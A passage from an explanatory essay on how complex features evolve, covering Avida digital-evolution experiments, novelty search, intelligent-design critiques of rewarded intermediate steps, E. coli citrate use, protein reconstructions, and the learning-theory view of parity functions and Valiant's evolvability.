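These comparisons show that harmful mutations helped overall, but not which ones. Covert searched for the helpful ones on the 50 lines of descent from the control. The lines contained 22,263 mutations, of which 1,746 lowered fitness when they occurred and 626 lowered it by more than 1 percent. Most of the 626 later disappeared or spread only because they were carried along with beneficial mutations. In 36 cases, a later mutation made the harmful one useful, and both survived in the most common genotype at the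 end of the run.

He examined one of the 36 cases closely. The harmful mutation undid an earlier improvement to the organism's copying code and lowered fitness by 9 percent. A neutral mutation followed, and then a third mutation produced EQU and raised fitness eightfold. Without the harmful mutation, the third would have reduced fitness by 99 percent.

Covert restarted evolution 20 times from the organism with the harmful mutation and 20 times from its fitter parent, with new harmful mutations disabled. All 20 populations from the mutant evolved EQU, but none from the parent did. When he restarted from the parent 20 more times with harmful mutations allowed, 13 populations evolved EQU. All 13 passed through a drop in fitness, nine by the original route and four by others. The parent had been on a fitness peak where its efficient copying code made it harder to evolve EQU.

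The same paired test gave a more modest result when applied to all 36 cases. Populations that started with the harmful mutation ended significantly fitter than those that started without it in 11 cases, and significantly less fit in none. In six of the 11, they ended more than ten times fitter because they gained new logic functions. In the other five, they copied themselves faster. The mutation made no clear difference in the remaining 25 cases.

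One of those 25 shows why. Two mutations together produced EQU, and the first to occur was harmful in one order and neutral in the other. In 50 restarts with all mutations allowed, 21 populations took the neutral route and 19 took the harmful one. The harmful mutation lowered fitness by about 4 percent, which was evidently not much of an obstacle, even when a neutral route was available.

Of the 626 substantially harmful mutations on winning lineages, the test confirmed 11, or fewer than 2 percent, as stepping stones. In a later account of the work, Covert calls the 11 necessary for the populations' continued evolution and says that without such events evolution stalls, possibly for very long periods. "Necessary" is a little strong, since each restart lasted only 20,000 updates and the populations might have evolved another way with more time. But it is well supported that harmful mutations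 are very rarely useful steps, and that a single one can determine whether a population evolves a complex function.

The benefit also depends on the mutation rate. Covert and colleagues report that substantially raising or lowering the rate reduced or eliminated the benefit, while letting organisms exchange genetic material did not. At low rates, the formula μ₁ × μ₂ / *s* explains the loss, because halving both mutation rates makes the pair of mutations a quarter as common. At high rates, a likely reason is that carriers of a promising harmful mutation pick up further damage before the helpful one arrives.

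### Small populations and changing rewards

Population size affects harmful steps in two opposing ways. A large population has more births, so it is more likely to produce a rare pair of mutations. In a small population, chance can spread a harmful mutation to every organism, and the second mutation can then occur at any later time. As a rule of thumb, chance outweighs selection when a fitness effect is below 1/(2*N), where N is the population size. That limit is a 5 percent loss among 10 organisms and a 0.005 percent loss among 10,000.

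In *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations*, Thomas LaBar and Christoph Adami evolved 100 Avida populations at each of several sizes for 250,000 generations. The ancestor was a 15-instruction program that could only copy itself, so a lineage needed a longer genome before it could perform many functions. The surviving populations of 10 organisms evolved a median of four logic functions, compared with one for populations of 1,000 and 10,000 and zero for the sizes in between.

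Genomes grew to about the same length in the smallest and largest populations, with medians of 35 and 36 instructions, but for different reasons. In the smallest populations, many of the added instructions were slightly harmful and spread by chance, while in the largest, nearly all were helpful when they first appeared. In both cases, the longer genomes had more code for later mutations to alter.

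Tiny populations can evolve complexity, but not reliably. Of the 100 populations of 10 organisms, 47 went extinct because their lengthening genomes accumulated so many harmful mutations that no offspring could reproduce. The median of four functions excludes those populations. Some of the advantage also came from the extra mutations that longer genomes undergo. When LaBar and Adami held the number of mutations per genome constant, no population of 10 went extinct and the median fell to two functions, still the highest for any population size. The advantage vanished when deletions were nine times as common as insertions, and the paper notes that a bias towards deletion is widespread in living things, especially bacteria.

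A change in the environment can also lower a population's fitness by making a useful feature useless or harmful. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019), in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, started with organisms that already performed XOR and EQU. XOR always earned an eightfold reward. EQU always earned a 32-fold reward in a static environment. In a "benign" environment that reward came and went in a cycle of about 30 generations, and in a "harsh" one it alternated with a 32-fold penalty. They ran 50 populations in each environment.

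Populations in the harsh environment evolved to lose EQU almost at once when it reduced fitness and to regain it quickly afterwards. Their genomes accumulated instructions that had once helped to perform EQU but that a mutation elsewhere had disabled. Canino-Koning and colleagues also made mutants that had lost EQU. A single further mutation, other than a reversal of the first, restored EQU more often in mutants of organisms from either changing environment than in mutants of those from the static one. A population that loses a function can therefore remain within a few mutations of regaining it.

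Whether changing rewards help populations find anything new is less clear. In the second half of the experiment, the researchers added rewards of about 1.2-fold for many other logic functions with up to three inputs. Populations in the benign environment discovered more of these functions than populations in the harsh one, where the huge changes in the reward for EQU outweighed such small rewards. The benign populations also seemed to perform more functions than the static ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper describes benign change as better for adapting to new environments, but its data support this only in comparison with harsh change.

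### Steps that look nothing like the goal

A step can also raise fitness while seeming to lead away from the goal. For X = 1100 and Y = 1010, the correct output for EQU is 1001. An experimenter who wanted EQU and knew nothing about how to build it might reward organisms for each output bit that matched the correct one.

| Output | Bits that match EQU, out of 4 | Fewest nands |
|---|---|---|
| XOR (0110) | 0 | 4 |
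| NAND (0111) | 1 | 1 |
| All zeros (0000) | 2 | – |
| AND (1000) | 3 | 2 |
| NOR (0001) | 3 | 4 |

If organisms are scored by how closely their output matches EQU's, one that computes XOR gets the lowest possible score, below one that outputs only zeros. But XOR is the exact opposite of EQU, so one more operation turns it into EQU. Similarity to EQU's output is therefore a poor measure here of how close an organism is to computing EQU. Lenski and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding other complete functions instead of partial matches to EQU.

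The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley took the problem to its logical conclusion and dropped the goal from the reward altogether. Their method, novelty search, scores a candidate only by how much its behaviour differs from what the search has already seen. The score is the average distance to the candidate's *k* nearest neighbours:

novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ dist(*x*, *y*ᵢ)

where *y*₁ to *y*ₖ are the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. A candidate that repeats something familiar scores close to zero, however good that behaviour is. One that does something unusual scores highly and leaves more offspring, even if it is no nearer to solving anything.

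In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots navigating a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, and the search mutated and selected these networks. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, measured in a straight line. The other, novelty search, rewarded them for finishing where other robots had not. Both versions succeeded in a fairly easy maze, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials.

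The harder maze had a dead end close to the goal, and the correct route first led away from the goal. Rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, no better than selecting robots at random, which succeeded in 4. Novelty search succeeded in 39. Robots that stopped in the dead end were soon no longer novel, so novelty search then favored robots that had gone elsewhere, including those that had moved away from the goal.

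Lehman and Stanley's measure of behaviour helped novelty search in this experiment. They described a robot's behaviour by where it finished, and the task was to finish in a particular place. A walled maze has a limited number of places, so a search that keeps visiting new ones will eventually reach the goal. They tested this by opening the outer wall, which let robots wander off indefinitely into new but useless places. Neither method then succeeded in more than 5 of 100 runs.

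The same difficulty would arise in Avida if any new output counted as novel. There are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit strings, and a 2003 run contained about 57 million births. Even if every organism output a unique string, a run would cover little more than 1 percent of the possibilities, and almost none of those strings would be the result of a logic function. The parasites in the experiment by Zaman and colleagues rewarded a much more useful kind of novelty, because only nine functions counted and EQU was one of them. So novelty can replace a graded reward when there are few possible behaviours or somebody has already narrowed them to interesting ones.

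Human taste can narrow the search. Picbreeder, a website that Stanley's research group built, showed visitors a set of small images, each generated by a simple neural network. Visitors picked the ones they liked, and the site mutated and combined the networks behind them to make the next set. Visitors could also publish an image for others to continue from. Over time they bred recognisable pictures of skulls, butterflies and cars, mostly without having set out to. Stanley has described breeding a car from another visitor's image of an alien face, when the eyes happened to move down and began to look like wheels.

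Brian Woolley and Stanley then tried to breed some of these images on purpose. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), they used the same kind of evolving network and rewarded candidates for resembling finished Picbreeder images. The attempts failed. The algorithm had produced these images before, so they blamed the objective. A search for cars would have discarded an alien face because it does not look much like a car.

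This is a reasonable explanation for part of the failure, but the comparison favours Picbreeder. Its visitors could stop at any image they found interesting, and the researchers chose their targets afterwards from among the successes. Reaching one particular image is much harder than reaching any interesting one. If Picbreeder started again from nothing, its visitors would probably not breed the same skull either. A better measure of resemblance than Woolley and Stanley's might also have helped the search. The failure does show that a reward that rises steadily with resemblance to the goal can still be useless if the stages that lead there score badly on it.

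### Starting with too many parts

Nearly all the routes described so far build a system up. McShea and Hordijk (2013), in *Complexity by Subtraction*, propose that evolution may also start with more parts than a system needs and lose the surplus. They measure complexity by the number of types of part, useful or not. By this measure complexity arises easily, because parts that vary independently tend to become different unless something keeps them alike.

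They illustrate the idea with a stone arch, which masons normally build over a frame. A large enough heap of stones probably contains an arch already, and removing the stones that carry no weight would expose it. The structure stands at every stage, so there is no useless half-arch to explain. Removing almost any stone from the intact heap makes no difference, but once the surplus is gone, the arch falls if it loses one more, so it would pass Behe's removal test.

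Their main evidence comes from a computer experiment that Hordijk and others had worked on earlier. It used a row of 149 cells, each black or white, that all updated at the same time by the same rule. Each cell's next colour depended only on its own colour and those of its three neighbours on each side. The whole row had to turn black if most cells started black, and white otherwise. A search program evolved rules for this task by mutating and recombining them and keeping the most accurate.

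The successful rules divided the row into black, white and chequered regions. The boundaries between regions moved along the row and collided, which combined local information into an overall answer. McShea and Hordijk compared the best rules from three generations of one run. In generation 16, the boundary between a chequered and a white region was up to 11 cells wide and cycled through four patterns. By generation 18 it was at most seven cells wide and had two patterns, and by generation 63 it was one cell wide and never changed. The simpler boundaries were better because they interfered with each other less. In one type of collision, the early rule needed a gap of seven cells to avoid interference from a neighbouring boundary, while the late rule needed only four.

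Selection did favour simplification here, since the task never changed and accuracy rose. However, only the pattern of behaviour became simpler. The rule that produced it had 128 entries throughout, and the early version could already do the task, though badly. The example therefore shows selection simplifying how a working system behaves, and gives little evidence about how the system came to work.

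The biological example is the skull, which had more types of bone in early land vertebrates than it has in mammals. The palaeontologist Christian Sidor traced the decline over 150 million years in mammals' extinct relatives. The most complex skulls disappeared as the average fell, and the same happened within separate subgroups, which suggests a steady pressure towards fewer bones. A skull with fewer joints is more rigid and may stand up better to chewing. McShea and Hordijk accept, however, that bones may be easier to lose than to gain, and that the older skulls may have needed all the bones they had.

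Subtraction explains how a system could come to depend on all its remaining parts, but only if the original heap contained a working arrangement. A complex logic function is much harder to find in a heap of instructions than weight-bearing stones are in a heap of stones. The ancestor in Nelson and Sanford's unrewarded Avida runs had several times as many instructions as it takes to copy a genome, and mutation alone never turned the surplus into XOR or EQU.

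## Did the experimenters build the answer into the rewards, and does nature supply such steps?

EQU evolved in Avida because the experimenters had chosen to reward NAND, AND and six other simple functions. Lenski and colleagues expected objections to this, and wrote in their paper that some readers might suggest they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex feature that could be built on simpler ones that were also useful. Supporters of intelligent design took up the phrase.

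The 23 successful populations evolved 23 different programs for EQU, and none of them was the one the researchers had written by hand. The weak form of the complaint, that the experimenters hid the solution in the software, is therefore false.

Critics who make the strong form of this objection accept that the programs evolved without help once the run had begun. They object that the experimenters supplied the useful intermediate steps by rewarding them, and that no population evolved the complex feature when those rewards were removed. On this view, the experiment shows that evolution can produce such a feature when someone has arranged the steps, but the argument over the flagellum was always about whether such steps existed. The computer scientist Winston Ewert made this point in a 2014 paper in the journal *BIO-Complexity*. He wrote that the real question is whether the requirement for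 useful intermediates "will be met in realistic cases", and that Avida had "simply assumed an answer".

### How much did the rewards help?

In 2009 Ewert, William Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks tried to put a number on the help. Marks, Dembski and Ewert (2017), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics*, explain the method at length. They treat evolution as a search through a set of possibilities, Ω, for any member of a target set, T. A single blind guess succeeds with probability *p* = |T|/|Ω|, and they call −log₂ *p* the endogenous information, which measures how hard the problem is. If a search that has some help succeeds with probability *q*, the active information is

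I₊ = log₂(*q*/*p*)

Each bit of active information therefore doubles the chance of success. Their example is a lock with ten up-down switches and one correct setting, which is a ten-bit problem. If the locksmith tells you how to set the first four switches, he has given you four bits, leaving six. Active information can also be negative, as when someone believes a false tip about the lock and does worse than a guesser.

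For Avida, they considered a genome with 85 instructions added to the 15 that copy it, and estimated that about one in a trillion of the possible 85-instruction sequences computes EQU, which is 39.9 bits of difficulty. This lets us estimate roughly how much the rewards helped in 2003. A population with all the rewards tested 12.2 million genotypes on average, and that many blind guesses would find EQU about once in 84,000 runs. EQU evolved in 46 percent of the populations, which is about 39,000 times as often, a difference of 15 bits. This figure is rough because the 2003 genomes started out shorter than the ones in the estimate, but only a very large error would make the help look small.

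The critics also ran Avida with some rewards removed. The table below shows how quickly each search found EQU, in successes per billion instructions executed. Each successful run counts as one divided by the number of instructions it needed, and each failure counts as zero. The second column of results is for a search they call a ratchet, which mutates one organism at a time and throws away any mutation that reduces its rewards.

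| Rewards removed | Avida | Ratchet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 25.30 |
| XOR, NOR | 1.36 | 16.26 |
| XOR, NOR, AND_N, OR | 0.62 | 6.72 |
| XOR, NOR, AND_N, AND | 0.52 | 8.05 |

These runs partly fill a gap in the original work, which jumped from two missing rewards to eight. With four missing, Avida's rate fell by about 70 percent, a steep loss but not a collapse. The critics tried only two of the seventy ways to remove four rewards, and they give no margins of error, so the difference between the last two rows may mean nothing. (The book says that in Avida the reward for OR looks more important than the reward for AND. Its own numbers point the other way, since the search did worse without AND.)

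Marks and his co-authors emphasize that the ratchet found EQU 11 to 15 times as fast as Avida did, and they conclude that evolution is a poor way to extract the information the programmers supplied. That may well be true, but Lenski and colleagues were not trying to find EQU quickly. In Avida the organisms have to copy themselves and compete for space, whereas in the ratchet an outside program does the copying and choosing. More interestingly, the ratchet never accepts a loss of reward and still finds EQU. This fits Covert's finding that populations could do without harmful steps, though they usually took longer.

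The critics also built *Minivida*, a simplified version of Avida for a web browser. Their most surprising result was that EQU could appear without rewards for simpler functions once they switched off the instructions they thought got in the way. With the usual settings, EQU appeared after 13.4 million trials in one run but had not appeared after 600 million in another. When only EQU was rewarded, it did not appear in more than two billion trials. With those instructions off, it appeared within 40,000 trials when the simpler functions were also rewarded.

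This last run weakens the claim that a complex function always needs rewarded intermediate steps. Removing useless instructions makes working programs a larger share of all programs, and once that share is large enough, a population can find one by chance. The steps matter when the finished feature is too rare to find this way. By the critics' own estimate, EQU in the full instruction set was rare enough for the steps to matter a lot.

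### Does help require a helper?

Both sides accept that EQU never evolved without rewards for simpler functions. Lenski and colleagues reported this result, and *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics* quotes their report approvingly as an admission. A summary by supporters, *Winston Ewert, William Dembski, and Robert Marks Publish Mainstream Scientific Paper* (2009), goes further and accuses Avida's programmers of "smuggling in" the information. The two sides disagree about where such information can come from.

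The critics base their answer on the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. When results are averaged over every possible way of scoring the candidates, no search method does better than any other, including blind guessing. A search that beats blind guessing must therefore suit its problem. The critics infer that somebody who knew about the problem must have chosen either the search or the environment.

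The lock shows why the second part does not follow. Suppose it clicks once for every switch in the right position. You can then flip one switch at a time, keep each change that adds a click, and open the lock in at most 11 tries, compared with an average of about 512 for guessing. If each of the 1,024 settings is instead assigned a random number of clicks, you can't learn anything about neighbouring settings from the clicks, and flipping one switch at a time is no better than guessing. The theorems average over all possible assignments, nearly all of which are of this random kind. Real genomes are different because an offspring with one mutation is built from almost entirely the same parts as its parent, and those parts obey the same physics. The offspring therefore usually does most of what its parent did, without anyone having to arrange this separately for each organ.

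The Panda's Thumb's *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015) replies along these lines, accepting the theorems but questioning what follows from them. In a simple model, organisms that reproduce and differ in fitness found fitter genotypes much more effectively than random guessing did. They had active information in the critics' sense, but it came from how fitness varied between similar genotypes, and the theorems do not show that a designer had to set up that pattern.

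Marks, Dembski and Ewert also argue that searching for an environment with enough information in it is exponentially harder than the original search. But their conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that the environment is drawn at random from all mathematically possible environments, and nobody has shown that environments arise that way.

Avida's designers chose the reward for each function, along with several other things. A reader's comment under *Deconstructing Avida* (Dembski, 2009) quotes the conclusions of the 2009 paper, which says that even the blank instructions in the ancestor gave some help, because the search did worse when it started from either of the other two kinds of blank. Another commenter, Nakashima, noted that the critics had found their information in the instruction set, the rewards and the starting conditions, which serve as Avida's physics and chemistry, and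 had found none entering while the program ran.

The experimenters chose to reward NAND and OR_N, but they did not choose whether the code for these functions would be useful in building EQU, which depends on logic. Equally large rewards for nine unrelated tasks might not have led to EQU. People also don't need to grade the rewards by hand. In the experiments by Zaman and colleagues, parasites had much the same effect as graded rewards, although people had still drawn up the list of functions.

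Ewert concluded in 2014 that irreducibly complex systems in computer simulations "will not generally evolve apart from intelligent aid", and that this prediction has so far passed the test (quoted in ID the Future's *Dr. Winston Ewert*, 2014). But every simulation has a programmer, so if choosing the environment counts as aid, no computer result could contradict the prediction.

### Are Avida's parts too simple?

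Ewert's second objection is that EQU is not irreducibly complex. He argues that the parts of an irreducibly complex system must themselves be improbable, and he calls Avida's parts trivial. A flagellum is made of proteins, each a long chain of amino acids that would be very unlikely to arise by chance, while an Avida program is made of single instructions drawn from a set of 26.

He gives a threshold for how improbable each part of a system must be. A run of Avida contains about 50 million organisms. If a system needs three parts, and each has a probability of 1/368, the chance of getting all three together is about one in 50 million, so we should expect to see the system once in a run by luck. Each part must therefore be rarer than 1/368. An instruction has a probability of at least 1/26, so it is too common to meet the threshold.

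Richard Hoppe's reply on The Panda's Thumb, *Once again, desperately dissing Avida*, points out that Behe's original definition contains no such requirement and that Ewert's version has odd results. If amino acids are too simple to be parts, then no single protein can be irreducibly complex, although several other opponents of evolution say that proteins are. Ewert could accept that conclusion, since Behe had never claimed that individual proteins were irreducibly complex. Hoppe's argument about the mousetrap is stronger. Ewert quotes Behe as saying that the bends in the hammer must be precise for the trap to work, and Hoppe answers that a hammer half as long, or bent into an S, would still kill mice.

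Hoppe also says that he cannot tell what 1/368 represents. It follows from the calculation above, but only for a system with three parts, and nobody claims that EQU has so few. If each part has a frequency of 1/26, a specified sequence of six is rarer than one in 300 million. The sensible measure for EQU is the combined frequency of all the programs that compute it, which Ewert and his co-authors had themselves put at one in a trillion. That is about 20,000 times too rare for chance to supply one in a run of 50 million organisms. Hoppe makes the same point with the experiment's control runs, in which none of roughly 2.5 billion organisms computed EQU.

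A third complaint in Ewert's paper, that there was no attempt to show that the parts were necessary, is mistaken. Lenski and colleagues arrived at the figure of 35 by replacing each instruction in turn to test whether it was needed.

### An instance of evolution in an invented world

Robert Pennock, a co-author of the Avida paper, was an expert witness at the Dover trial. In his testimony, he said of Avida, "we're not simulating evolution. Evolution is actually happening." In *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence*, Pennock (2007) discusses what, in general, separates a simulation of something from another instance of it.

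The distinction matters in practice because a simulation can leave out something important. A simulated rainstorm is not real rain, and a meteorologist who left out evaporation would get the wrong answer. But a simulated chess game is a real chess game. Which of these Avida resembles depends on what evolution requires. Lenski and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who says that evolution will occur wherever there is replication, variation and competition in which some variants do better than others. Avida has all three, so Pennock is right by this definition. A definition that excluded Avida would probably also exclude some bacteria in a flask.

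TeachEngineering's *Introduction to Digital Evolution Handout Answers*, a set of notes for schoolteachers, repeats a description of Avida as "an instance of evolution in a modeled environment". The evolution is real, but people designed the environment and chose what to reward and by how much. Results about the evolutionary process should therefore carry over to other evolving populations, but those that depend on the generous rewards Nelson and Sanford criticised may not.

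The experimenters answered the charge that they had rigged the rewards by saying that useful simpler functions are "precisely what evolutionary theory requires". Hoppe adds that nobody can test a theory while leaving out the conditions it requires. This fully answers the accusation of cheating, and the experiment shows that selection can build such a system when the steps are rewarded.

It does not answer Ewert's question about realistic cases. Hoppe responds that the real world is full of gradients, which is true but too general, since a bacterium may live among many gradients and none of them may lead to a flagellum. No experiment in Avida can show that nature rewarded the steps toward a given organ. To show that, biologists have to find the steps that produced a particular feature in a living thing and measure what each one did.

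### Citrate in a flask of *E. coli*

The best-recorded case comes from Lenski's own laboratory. In 1988 he started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical ancestors. Each day his team moved a small sample of every population to fresh liquid, and they regularly froze some of the bacteria so they could revive them later. The liquid contained a little glucose for food and a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot take in when oxygen is present. A cell that could take in citrate would have a large food supply that the others could not use.

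No population evolved the ability to grow on citrate for more than 30,000 generations, until one did at about generation 31,500. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (2008), Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski asked whether this was a single very rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or whether earlier changes had made it possible or more likely. They revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again.

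| Replay experiment | Populations | New citrate users |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 4 |
| Second | 340 | 5 |
| Third | 2,800 | 8 |

All 17 citrate users came from ancestors from generation 20,000 or later. The researchers found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. If one rare mutation had been enough in any genome, the early bacteria should have produced some citrate users too, so something had changed by generation 20,000.

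In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Jeffrey Barrick and colleagues (2012) sequenced 29 genomes from the population's history and divided the evolution of the new ability into three stages. Potentiation is the earlier change that made the ability reachable. Actualization is the mutation that first produced it. *E. coli* already had a gene, *citT*, for a protein that lets citrate into the cell, but the gene was off when oxygen was present. A stretch of DNA containing the gene was accidentally duplicated, and one copy landed next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present. The first citrate users grew very badly on citrate. Refinement is the series of later mutations, beginning with extra copies of the duplicated stretch, that made their descendants good at using it.

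So this was co-option, in which an old gene came under the control of a new switch. It was also a modest innovation by Behe's standards, since the transporter and all the machinery for digesting citrate inside the cell already existed. It is valuable as evidence because researchers can use the frozen samples to check whether selection favoured each step when it happened.

Selection clearly rewarded refinement, because the improved citrate users took over most of the population. Potentiation took longer to work out. Erik Quandt and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation in the Lenski evolution experiment*, traced part of it to a mutation in *gltA*, a gene for an enzyme in the cell's central metabolism. This mutation helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a waste product they release while feeding on glucose. It later helped the first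 feeble citrate users avoid extinction. Selection had therefore rewarded the mutation for one benefit before it provided another, much as happened with NAND in Avida. After citrate use improved, the mutation became harmful, and further mutations in *gltA* reversed its effect.

Dacia Leon and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential until competition subsides*, then put the actualizing citrate mutation into bacteria from many points in the first 31,500 generations. It was already slightly beneficial in the original ancestor. They argue that it failed to spread there because other mutations, which improved growth on glucose, were much more beneficial and outcompeted it. Some of those mutations would then have made the citrate mutation harmful for a time. It became beneficial again only after further changes, when the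 easy improvements had mostly run out.

Rewarding a step toward a complex feature does not guarantee that the feature will evolve, because selection may favor other steps with larger rewards. The first step toward citrate use was available and beneficial from the beginning, but selection favored other changes that were more beneficial, and these blocked the route to citrate use for thousands of generations. As of that 2018 study, eleven of the twelve populations had still not evolved citrate use after thirty years.

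Experimenters could change the size of the reward too. In *Rapid evolution of citrate utilization by Escherichia coli by direct selection requires citT and dctA*, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich (2016) grew *E. coli* with citrate and little or nothing else to eat, and obtained 46 independent citrate users, some within as few as 12 generations. Minnich had testified for the school board at Dover, and he and his coauthors argue that the original result was no great innovation. The genetics do look similar in both experiments, but the comparison also shows how much depends on what the environment rewards. A faint ability to use citrate gave almost no advantage when glucose arrived every day, but a large one when citrate was nearly the only food.

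### A ring that came to need a third protein

The second case is much older, and there are no stored samples to study. Cells use a pump called the V-ATPase to make some of their compartments acidic. The pump includes a ring of proteins that turns in the membrane. The ring has two kinds of protein in animals and most other organisms with complex cells, but fungi, including yeast, have three, called Vma3, Vma11 and Vma16. Yeast that lacks any one of them has no working pump. By the removal test, the fungal ring is irreducibly complex, and it has one more essential part than the rings of fungi's relatives.

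In *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (2012), Gregory Finnigan, Victor Hanson-Smith and colleagues worked out how the machine gained its third part. They compared the protein sequences of many living species, inferred the most probable sequences of the extinct ancestors, made the genes for them, and put those genes into yeast. They found that Vma3 and Vma11 descend from one ancestral protein whose gene was duplicated. The reconstructed ancestor could do the work of both in yeast that lacked them.

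Each protein in the ring has to bind its neighbours on both sides. The ancestor could fit into several positions. After the duplication, one copy lost the ability to bind a certain neighbour and the other lost a different binding ability, so each could fit into only some of the positions and both were needed to fill the ring. The researchers introduced a single historical mutation from each lineage into the ancestral protein, and these two changes were enough to make both copies necessary.

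This is Muller's process without the advantage, since the researchers found no sign that the third protein ever improved the pump. While both copies could do everything, losing an ability in one did no harm because the other still had it, and the second loss did no harm as long as it was of a different ability. The duplication and both losses may well have been neutral and spread by chance, but nobody has shown this. Growth in a modern laboratory yeast is a coarse measure of fitness in a fungus that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, and it could have missed a small benefit.

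If all three steps were neutral, the pathway would have a degree of irreducible complexity of three by Behe's second definition. It happened anyway, probably because the lineage did not have to wait for one particular mutation. Many different mutations can spoil a grip. The low probabilities in Behe's argument apply to pathways where each unselected step must be a specific, rare mutation.

The ring is therefore weak evidence about how new abilities arise, because its two-part ancestor was already a working pump, and the study does not explain where that ancestor came from. It is strong evidence for the narrower point that counting indispensable parts is a bad way to measure how much selection has achieved.

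### More recent reconstructions

Later studies have used the same method on proteins that did gain something. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, consists of four protein chains that cooperate, so that when one binds oxygen, the others bind it more easily. In *Origin of complexity in haemoglobin evolution*, Arvind Pillai and colleagues (2020) traced its evolution from a protein that worked singly, through one that worked in pairs without cooperating. Putting just two historical changes into the paired ancestor made it assemble strongly into fours. The same changes made it bind oxygen less tightly and even produced some cooperation, because the surface where the chains meet was already connected, through the protein's structure, to the place where oxygen binds. Cooperation helps an animal both collect oxygen and release it, so selection could have favoured the final steps. The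 experiments do not show whether the earlier pairing brought any benefit.

Rubisco, the enzyme plants use to capture carbon dioxide, comes closest to the earlier two-protein example with invented numbers. In plants, the enzyme needs a small additional protein. Luca Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of increased complexity and specificity at the dawn of form I Rubiscos*, reconstructed ancestral enzymes from before and after that protein joined. The early enzyme worked without it. Adding the protein made the enzyme more efficient and better at distinguishing carbon dioxide from oxygen, and later changes made the enzyme depend on it. The protein was therefore useful before the enzyme needed it, as Muller had expected. The enzymes were measured in test tubes, however, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that the better enzyme made the organism fitter.

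In *Evolutionary resurrection of flagellar motility via rewiring of the nitrogen regulation system*, Tiffany Taylor and colleagues (2015) describe an experiment that resembles the one Behe asked for. They deleted the gene that switches on the flagellum in the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and left the bacteria to starve unless they could move to new food. Within four days some of them were swimming. A first mutation made a related switch, which normally controls nitrogen uptake, so overactive that it began to turn on the flagellar genes as well. A second made the switch better at turning on those genes and worse at controlling nitrogen uptake. Selection favoured each mutation at once because it improved movement, even though the bacteria's use of nitrogen became disordered, rather as Avida's organisms lost AND when they gained EQU. But the several dozen genes for the flagellum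 itself were already in the cells, and the bacteria only had to evolve a way to switch it on. The experiment therefore leaves the question of how the flagellum's parts first came together where Behe's critics left it. Some of the parts have known functions, but the order of the steps has not been measured.

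## What does learning theory say about when partial progress is needed?

Computer scientists can choose a target and calculate how long a learner would need to reach it, with or without easier targets on the way, whereas biologists have to find out case by case whether natural selection favored the steps toward an organ. Computer scientists have done such calculations for evolving populations and for neural networks, the programs behind most present-day AI. In both, the time needed depends mainly on how many things the learner has to get right at once before any of them is rewarded.

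### How a network learns

A neural network turns inputs into an output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes on some function of the total. Training usually starts from random weights and a measure of error, such as the average squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. For each weight *w*, calculus gives the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error would change if that weight alone rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the error:

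new *w* = old *w* − η × slope

where η sets the size of the step. Engineers usually estimate the slopes from a small random batch of examples, which makes the method *stochastic* gradient descent, or SGD, and repeat the step thousands or millions of times.

Mutation tries changes blindly, whereas gradient descent calculates a helpful direction for every weight at once. But it relies on slopes, which only describe the effects of small changes. If no small change brings the output closer to the right answers, all the slopes are zero and the weights don't change.

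### Targets that give no early signal

EQU shows how this can happen. If we write the bits as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, EQU of two bits *a* and *b* is their product, *ab*.

| *a* | *b* | EQU (*ab*) | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The correlation between two columns is the average of their row-by-row products. For *a* and AND this is (1 − 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, so a learner that has picked up only on *a* has already made partial progress toward AND. For *a* and EQU it is (1 − 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0, and the same is true for *b* and EQU. Neither bit alone helps predict EQU, but the two together determine it.

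A longer product of this kind is a parity, which is +1 when an even number of its bits are −1. Suppose the target is the product of three bits out of 30, and the learner doesn't know which three. There are 4,060 possible sets. A guess with two of the three bits right agrees with the target exactly half the time, the same as a guess with none right. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that a learner testing such guesses gets no hint about which bits are correct until it has the whole set. If the product has ten bits, there are about 30 million sets to try.

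The examples contain enough information to identify the hidden set. If the labels have no errors, a computer can treat each example as an equation and solve the equations, which stays fast even for long parities. Parities are hard for learners, such as natural selection, that can only propose an answer and find out how well it scores.

### Which functions can evolve?

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant tries to work out which functions a population could evolve with realistic numbers of organisms and generations. An organism in his model computes some function *r* of *n* conditions, such as whether to make a protein given which other proteins are present. For every combination of conditions there is a best response, and together these responses make up an ideal function *f*. The organism's performance is the correlation between the two:

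Perf(*r*) = Σ *f*(*x*) *r*(*x*) *D*(*x*)

where *D*(*x*) is how often the combination *x* occurs. Performance is 1 if the organism always responds correctly, 0 if it does no better than a coin toss, and −1 if it is always wrong.

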